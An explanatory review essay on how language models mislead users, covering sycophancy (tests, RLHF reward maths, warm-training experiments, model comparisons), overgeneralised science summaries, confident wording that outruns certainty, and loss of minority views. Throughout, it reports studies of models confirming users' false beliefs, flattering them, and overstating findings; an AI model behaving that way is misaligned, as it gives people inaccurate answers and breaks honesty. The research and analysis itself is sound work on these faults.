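To test directly whether how well a community is documented affects a model's answers about it, researchers could pair facts of similar importance and difficulty, one from a well-documented community and one from a poorly documented one, and have members of both communities check the answers. They would need to record wrong answers separately from abstentions, because only a wrong answer replaces what the community knows with something false.

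## Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. It makes a model's answer depend on what the user already seems to believe, whereas a skew inherited from training text affects everyone who asks the same question in the same words. If one user thinks that Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1932 and another thinks it opened in 1936, a sycophantic model confirms both dates. Its errors lean towards each user's opinion rather than consistently towards earlier or later dates.

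### Politeness, deference and revision

A test for sycophancy has to distinguish it from agreement that is harmless or correct. Suppose a model answers 1934 when nobody suggests a date.

| Behaviour | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user suggests 1932 without giving a reason, and the model confirms it. | Ask again without the suggestion. The answer returns to 1934. |
| Politeness | A user suggests 1932, and the model kindly calls it an easy mistake but gives 1934. | Take out the kind words. The date is still 1934. |
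| Deference to a user who knows better | The model says the bridge is closed. A user reports driving across it this morning, and the model accepts that it has reopened. | Have the user admit to guessing. The model should stop giving way. |
| Revision in the light of evidence | The model says the closure is for maintenance. A user pastes an engineer's report of cracked piers, and the model changes its explanation. | Have the user paste the report but argue for maintenance. The model should still follow the report. |

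Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is true. The engineer's report could be wrong, and following it would still be reasonable. Conversely, if a model usually answers 1932 but switches to the correct year, 1934, because a user guesses it, the switch shows the same fault that leads to wrong answers. A test that counts only switches to wrong answers misses such cases.

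### How far an opinion should count

Even an unexplained opinion is some evidence, since people are more likely to suggest a date if it is right. Suppose a model gives 1932 a probability of 20%, and users are three times as likely to suggest 1932 when it is right as when it is wrong. If a user suggests 1932, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by three, giving 3 to 4, or about 43%. A model that jumps to 80% has multiplied the odds by 16, which is more than the suggestion justifies.

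Nobody knows how much a real user's opinion should change a model's answer, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a question. The first mentions no opinion, the second attributes an opinion to an unnamed person, and the third has the user state the same opinion as their own. If the probability the model gives to that opinion rises from 20% in the first version to 43% in the second and 60% in the third, the extra 17 percentage points count as sycophancy. The method doesn't require known correct answers, so it could be applied to moral judgments and to predictions of how a conversation will end. Several models showed sycophantic shifts. In models that normally react too little to evidence, the shift sometimes brought the answer closer to the one Bayes' rule gives, but only by accident.

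The comparison may overstate or understate the bias. A user may be better informed than an unnamed person, in which case some of the 17-point gap is justified. The unnamed person's opinion may also hint at the user's own, as Atwell and colleagues expect, and that would make the measured gap too small.

### How ratings reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is an early account of where sycophancy comes from. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied the human preferences that developers use in post-training and found that, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

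Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference passes into a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the most common version, the gap in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time, the agreeing answer gets one more unit of reward than the correction.

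When developers train a model on this reward, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, because a model trained on reward alone can end up far from ordinary text. The training procedure maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. A large β makes drifting expensive. The best solution has a simple form:

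π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *r* its reward. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are then scaled to add up to one. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define β the other way up, so their formula has β*r* in place of *r*/β.)

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and agreeing earns one extra unit. At β = 1, the weight of agreement becomes 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815, against 0.70 for correction, so agreement rises to 0.815/1.515, or about 54%. At β = 0.5 the factor is exp(2) = 7.389, and agreement rises to 76%. Other starting points give quite different results:

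| Original rate of agreement | Extra reward for agreeing | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% | 5% |
| 2% | +1 | 5% | 13% |

The same procedure reduces sycophancy if raters reward corrections. In percentage points, it changes the rate of sycophancy little on questions where the original model is almost never sycophantic, and most on questions the model answers inconsistently.

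These figures apply when all agreeing answers earn the same reward. Suppose instead that every correction earns 1, nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, and the tenth earns 3 because it is especially charming. Agreeing answers then earn 0.3 on average, less than corrections. With a heavy penalty for drift (β = 4), training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 27%. With a light penalty (β = 0.5), training raises it to 71%, because the exponential factor gives much more weight to the rare charming answer. Real training only approximates the formula, so the percentages would differ.

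Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. Reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the theory doesn't imply that rating-based training makes every answer more sycophantic.

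### What raters prefer

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect the second problem to be worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, but have not tested this.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human ratings. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena the votes of people comparing chatbots, and Community Alignment the choices of annotators in five countries. An automated grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

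| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement occurs when the user is right, which weakens the explanation that raters simply like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on some claims that needed correcting. Even a preference for justified agreement could cause problems if a reward model learns only that agreement scores well and then also rewards agreement with false claims.

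Training can also enlarge a small preference for agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. If agreement alone explained this imbalance, agreeing would add about 0.35 units of reward, enough at β = 0.5 to raise agreement from 30% to 47%. This is only a rough illustration, because preferred answers differ in other ways too, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings.

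Automated graders can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 attractive values, such as empathy. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. The researchers then used such instructions to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions promoted a value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. These values were chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

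Users don't necessarily want more agreement than chatbots already give them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used an experiment with 1,500 participants to compare an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot already tended to take the user's side, however, so the result shows that users' demand for agreement has a limit, not that they dislike agreement.

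### Training models to sound warm

Sycophancy can also increase without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound friendlier: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations more warmly, with more empathy and validating language but the same factual content, and checked a random sample of 50 rewrites. They then trained the models on the rewritten conversations and compared each original model with its version after two passes through them.

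The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and resistance to conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The researchers used 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others. They asked every question in 18 versions, in which the user either stated a wrong belief or did not, and added one of eight personal remarks or none. The remarks expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model, or said how much depended on the answer. GPT-4o marked the replies, and the researchers validated its marks against human judgments.

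On plain questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warm training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points, smaller than the range of 10 to 30 in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models changed with what the user added:

| What the user adds | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
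|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. In the analysis of false beliefs, 6.8 points of the 11-point gap were already present when the user stated no opinion. Only the increase above 6.8 points is sycophancy in the narrow sense of moving towards a stated belief. The 6.8 points seem to reflect a broader reluctance to contradict. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example in its summary of the paper. When asked whether coughing prevents heart attacks, a warm model called it "fascinating" that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

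Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks to find out whether warmth itself was responsible:

- **General ability.** Warm and original models scored about the same on broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained more errors. After adjusting for length, the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points.
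- **Cold training.** Three of the models trained on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions.** Telling three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, produced similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Cold training is the most informative check because it rules out the possibility that any retraining on these conversations reduces accuracy. But the two sets of rewrites may have differed in more than warmth. For example, a neutral style might encourage the model to state a correction early.

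The experiment is a limited model of commercial practice. All five models date from 2024, and each received a single extra round of training on rewritten replies. A large developer can combine many stages of post-training and reward accuracy as well as tone. Messages that mix sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. However, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies building companion apps often use similarly simple retraining, on more intimate conversations. The experiment shows that this way of adding warmth can reduce accuracy, but not that every warm model must be less accurate. The researchers suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly, such as skilled therapists.

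### Seeking approval or trusting too much

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that much sycophancy comes from excessive trust in whatever appears in the context, rather than from seeking the user's approval, the usual explanation. They tested four recent models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, adding a statement in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the statement far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the user made it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

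The researchers also told the models who would read the answer. In one version it was the user, who might respond, and in the other it was only an independent grader checking factual accuracy. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both. In open models, the researchers then found a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy but also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

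The ratings may still be a cause, because training on them could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight in general, and that habit would persist when no user is watching. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and trust in the context alone doesn't explain that difference.

### Whether newer models agree less

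In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI as concluding that problems of personality and behaviour should block a launch. OpenAI then scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the reasoning version. A model trained against such a score should do well on a similar one, so early results from real conversations are better evidence. In those conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

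Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6, but also reports slightly more replies that are too discouraging or moralising.

Other researchers have found large differences between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models from several companies on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Rates were highest when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, averaging 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for open-minded users. Many assistants now store a profile of each user, so the researchers also tested the models with a one-paragraph profile of that user placed before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 21.4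 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

A low rate of agreement can also mean that a model rarely changes its mind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted a suggestion that conflicted with their first answer. Half of the suggestions were correct:

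| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most well-supported corrections. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of those corrections, along with most unsupported suggestions. Neither model distinguished well between good and bad reasons to change its answer, and a test that recorded only the first column would not have shown this.

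The longest comparison over time shows no recent improvement, though it measures how balanced models' advice is rather than whether they confirm false claims. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each request described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Many of these decisions have no right answer, and a one-sided list of true arguments is selective rather than false. Models may therefore have become less willing to confirm false claims without giving more balanced advice.

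In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants made choices about matters such as investments and public policy, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Although its advice was one-sided, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. A more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap. The likeliest explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments while discounting some of its support for their own leanings. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that sycophantic advice would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

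## Conclusions broader or surer than the evidence

Even without sycophancy, a language model can overstate a conclusion for a user who has no opinion on it. If a chatbot summarises a medical paper, the summary may apply the result to more people, places or times than the study covered. This is overgeneralisation, stating a conclusion more broadly than its source supports. A summary can also describe the right patients and period but make the result sound more certain than the evidence allows.

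### One trial, four altered sentences

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, discuss a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In simplified form, its conclusion was: "Among young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks." Each row of this table changes one thing about that sentence:

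| Change | Altered sentence | What else it would take to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the population | Weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. | Trials in adults |
| Move from past to present tense | Among young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controls blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. | Evidence that patients outside the trial respond in the same way |
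| Turn the finding into a recommendation | Doctors should prescribe weekly dulaglutide to young people with type 2 diabetes. | Evidence on side effects, cost and rival drugs |
| Raise the certainty | The trial proved beyond doubt that, among young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. | Repeated trials with the same result |

A summary by Llama 3.3 70B called a drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, but left out the doses, the 26-week timeframe and the comparison with a placebo.

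A summary can use a cautious verb and still apply a finding too broadly. Llama 3.3 also wrote that a study "suggests" that enoxaparin prevents blood clots better than aspirin after hip or knee replacement. The study covered only patients with osteoarthritis and the first 90 days after surgery.

Broadening a claim usually also makes it less certain. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that a drug works in young people and, if it does, 70% likely that it also works in adults. Then it is only 63% likely to work in both. A model that drops "young" without weakening the verb therefore overstates both who the drug works for and how certain the finding is.

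### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee gave four older models 200 abstracts to summarise, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. In March 2025 they tested six newer models, using only the medical abstracts. Some of the ten models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

A text counted as generalised if its conclusions included a generic statement, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. A generic statement describes a category without specifying how many of its members it covers. "Children like sweets", for example, could be about some, most or all children. The standard was fidelity to the source, so the coders did not judge whether a broader claim was true. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement was good,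 at 0.79 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of them did so more often:

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
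| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The paper's headline result is that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures are each model's share of overgeneralised cases minus the 20% share for the originals.

ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened claims far more often than they narrowed them. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o turned 48 restricted abstracts into generalised summaries and made the opposite change three times, while Llama 3.3 generalised 71 and made the opposite change twice. Claude 2 broadened 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so its changes look more like random error than bias.

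Summaries by later Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals either, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries, close to the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the six models that did overgeneralise.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how cautious the source is. Of the 100 science abstracts, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, and that number rose only to 91 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. For the medical abstracts, it rose from 20 to 50.

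Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across models, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (*p* = 0.02, just inside the researchers' cut-off of 0.025). DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 percentage points, but Llama 3.3's rose by only four. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of it more, but they have not tested that explanation. They also tried only one such instruction, so another wording might work better.

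### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise research for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

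The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a quarter of the experts' summaries generalised, the odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 1.6 to 1, so 62% of the models' summaries would generalise, about two and a half times the experts' share.

The pooled figure also obscures large differences between models. When models were compared with the experts separately, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from versions of GPT-4, and none came from a Claude model.

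*Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, because specialists write it for other specialists. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate. For example, Utrecht University headlined its news item about this research *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. The headline turns a result about six of ten models into a present-tense statement about leading chatbots, so it would count as generalised under the study's own rules.

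### Why models might favour broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters in post-training prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise and qualified ones. They cite studies in which training on human ratings made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. They also point to ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, which generalised less than most of the other new models. But one model is weak evidence, and it could have differed from the rest for many reasons.

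Training text is another possible source of overgeneralisation. Scientists often generalise beyond their own data, and a model trained on their papers may learn to do the same. This could explain why models overgeneralise at all, but it doesn't readily explain why ChatGPT-4o did so more than GPT-4 Turbo, or Llama 3.3 more than Llama 2. Testing either explanation would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

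### Whether a broader sentence is a mistake

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that models loosen the wording of abstracts but doubts that this distorts the evidence. He argues that abstracts are unusually short and cautious, while discussion sections routinely go much further. Readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. In his view, the study detects departures from the text but can't separate exaggeration from the ordinary inferences that scientists make.

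The coding rules give this objection more force. The researchers define generic statements as present-tense statements, so a restricted text can hardly become generic without a change of tense. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. The measure therefore largely tracks tense, and changes of tense vary in importance:

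- One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently after reading the second version.
- Another abstract reported that an operation on the veins of the leg was safe and "could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical option. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". An operation can succeed technically without helping the patient, so "effective" makes a further claim.

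The study counts each of these as one overgeneralisation.

Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate this objection, arguing that a user who asks only for a summary has asked for the source's conclusion, not the model's extension of it. That is a reasonable standard for the task, and their tests on full articles partly answer the complaint about abstracts, since articles normally include a discussion section. But their figures measure how often models departed from the source's wording, not how often this produced a false or unsupported claim.

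The effect of wording also depends on how readers interpret it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) asked laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to interpret generic statements about research, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged these statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and both models rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write a generic sentence with unstated limits that neither a model nor a lay reader will infer. This weakens the defence that everyone understands a summary to be approximate. However, the study tested how models rate sentences, and a model that reads generic statements broadly does not necessarily write broader summaries.

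Newer models may behave differently. Grawitch gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the study's three prompts, using the paper itself as the text, and found that the generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this test anecdotal. The paper is also an unusual text to test with, because it describes the fault at length and might lead a model to avoid it.

### Comparing wording with the chance of being right

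To tell whether a claim sounds too sure, researchers need to compare how certain its wording sounds with how likely it is to be right. They can estimate that likelihood with calibration tests, but they need readers to judge the wording. If readers take "almost certain" to mean 95%, and the claims a model describes that way are right only 70% of the time, the wording overstates the model's reliability by 25 percentage points.

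In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured how people turn expressions of uncertainty into numbers. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences that described somebody's belief in a statement using one of 14 expressions, such as "likely" or "almost certain". Readers could not check the statements, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets, so their answers reflected the expressions rather than the facts. Individuals varied, but as a group they gave steadily higher numbers to more confident expressions. Seven of the ten models tested matched the most common human answers better than an individual person did on average. Most of the models therefore have the vocabulary to express different degrees of certainty.

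In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge the truth of political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already checked. For each statement, the model explained its verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers adjusted against known answers. They then used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings to score how assertive each explanation sounded.

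The rank correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3. Certainty scores varied widely, while assertiveness scores clustered near the middle of the scale, so a reader would have struggled to tell GPT-4's more certain verdicts from its less certain ones by their tone.

A correlation measures whether wording and certainty rise together, but not whether the wording is too strong overall, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Consider a model that writes "certainly" when it has a 60% chance of being right and "beyond all doubt" when it has a 90% chance. Its rank correlation is perfect, yet it sounds too sure in both cases. An explanation can also be assertive for good reason, such as when it states several well-established facts in support of an uncertain verdict. A single score for the whole explanation would not separate those facts from the verdict.

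### Hedging without information

A model can also hedge often without telling the reader much. Bakhshi (*Saying More Than They Know*, 2026) distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but doesn't connect a claim to any evidence. A closing remark that something "remains an open question" can be performed hesitancy if the text doesn't show why it is open.

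Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts and 75 by non-experts, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with 75 essays by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model marked the features of each text. The table gives some of the averages:

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences | 6 | 6 | 11 |
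| Groups of three parallel phrases per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Essays that end by leaving the question open | 3% | 8% | 24% |

The models used about twice as much performed hesitancy as either group of people, but fewer genuine markers than the experts. Bakhshi combines such counts into a score for rhetoric that outruns its evidence:

δ = (ρ × *ε*ₚ) / (*ε*g + 1)

Here ρ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, *ε*ₚ the number of instances of performed hesitancy per sentence, and *ε*g the number of genuine markers per sentence. An essay of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 10 instances of performed hesitancy and 25 genuine markers scores 0.2 × 0.1 / 1.25 = 0.016. The average score was 0.017 for the models, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.009 for experts.

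The formula multiplies by performed hesitancy, so a text that has none gets a score of zero, however boldly it overclaims. Bakhshi's own example of overclaiming would score zero because it shows no hesitancy. It begins "Without question" and says that sleep deprivation "destroys" the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. Genuine markers hardly affect the score, because the denominator is about 1.28 for an average expert essay and 1.24 for an average model essay, a difference of 3%.

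The individual counts are more informative than the combined score, but they also have limits. Bakhshi instructed the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", but the human writers had no such instruction. He thinks this reduced the models' performed hesitancy, though the instruction could equally have increased it. He did not formally check the automatic marking against human coders. The framework covers only wording, so it can't show whether any claim in the essays was less likely to be true than it sounded.

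### Belief, knowledge and fact

Certainty can also change when a model reports what someone else thinks. "The patient knows she is allergic to penicillin" implies that she has the allergy, but "The patient believes she is allergic to penicillin" does not. Summarizing the second sentence as "The patient is allergic to penicillin" therefore overstates it.

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models distinguish knowledge from belief in a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Euronews (2025), they found that chatbots did not distinguish the certainty of "I know it will rain tomorrow" from the uncertainty of "I believe it will rain tomorrow". The models also had trouble recognizing that a person's belief can rest on false information. The researchers warned that such confusion could distort medical diagnoses and court judgments.

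This fault can produce the opposite error to sycophancy. Suppose a user writes, "I believe Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1932. What do I believe about the bridge?" The right answer is that the user believes it opened in 1932. A model that replies only that the bridge opened in 1934 gives the correct date but doesn't say what the user believes. In a legal or medical interview, a person's belief may be exactly what needs to be recorded.

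Belem and colleagues measured a version of the same problem, in which models partly replaced a speaker's certainty with their own. In a further test, they used trivia that most people know to be true or false and again asked how likely the speaker thought each statement was. The truth of the statement should make no difference, since the speaker expressed the same certainty either way. But the six best models' answers averaged seven points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed.

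The researchers also show how this can affect news headlines. In June 2024 they gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". For the claim that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline about what scientists "conclude". For the claim that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Compared with the passages, the headlines expressed more certainty about the claim that the wider evidence supports and less about the claim that the evidence contradicts.

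Both changes bring the headlines closer to the truth, but they misrepresent the passages, and a reader of the headlines would not know that the two teams had expressed the same confidence. The same tendency would do more damage where the model's prior view is wrong or out of date, because the model would then play down the result that should correct it.

### What readers take from the wording

Readers notice how assertive a model sounds. In a survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of explanations from 0 to 10. Their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the automatic assertiveness scores, but only 0.15 with the model's certainty. The second correlation is low partly because the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, but it was still only 0.19 for the original explanations.

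The survey did not test whether readers who notice a tone also believe it. Belem and colleagues cite several experiments in which people changed their estimate of whether a model was right when its answer contained expressions of uncertainty. If those expressions don't correspond to the model's accuracy, readers who respond to them sensibly will still trust the wrong answers.

A conversational style can also raise trust without claiming any particular level of certainty. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more users trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar say this happens because a conversational style weakens what they call the negative machine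 heuristic, people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored because it addresses the user's exact question.

The study shows that fluent delivery can lead people to trust a false answer. It concerns conversational manner, so it doesn't show that removing a "may" or a "probably" would have the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm made them less accurate, so a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier could increase its errors while making users less likely to look for them. Liao and Sundar found that tools for checking answers made users more sceptical.

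## Loss of variety across answers and models

A chatbot's answers on a subject can mislead as a group even when each one is true and properly hedged. Suppose the council built Pellow Mill Bridge both to shorten the road to market and to give work to unemployed men. If a thousand people ask a language model why the council built it, and every answer gives only the first reason, each person gets a true answer but none of them learns about the unemployed men.

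Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, gives the example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer is defensible but leaves out the other main schools of economic thought. Peterson suspects this is a bigger problem than hallucination, because people can often correct a false date easily, whereas many questions have no single answer to check against.

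### How a majority view takes over

Suppose 90% of the pages about the bridge's purpose mention the market and 10% mention unemployment, and that pretraining has given the model the same probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then produces the unemployment explanation in one answer out of ten. But if generation squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, its share becomes

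0.10² / (0.10² + 0.90²) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2%

Squaring the probabilities raises the odds against the minority view from 9:1 to 81:1. If a second model learns from these answers and generation squares the probabilities again, the odds become 6,561:1 and the view's share falls to about 0.015%. Squaring only enlarges an existing lead, so two views at exactly 50% would stay there.

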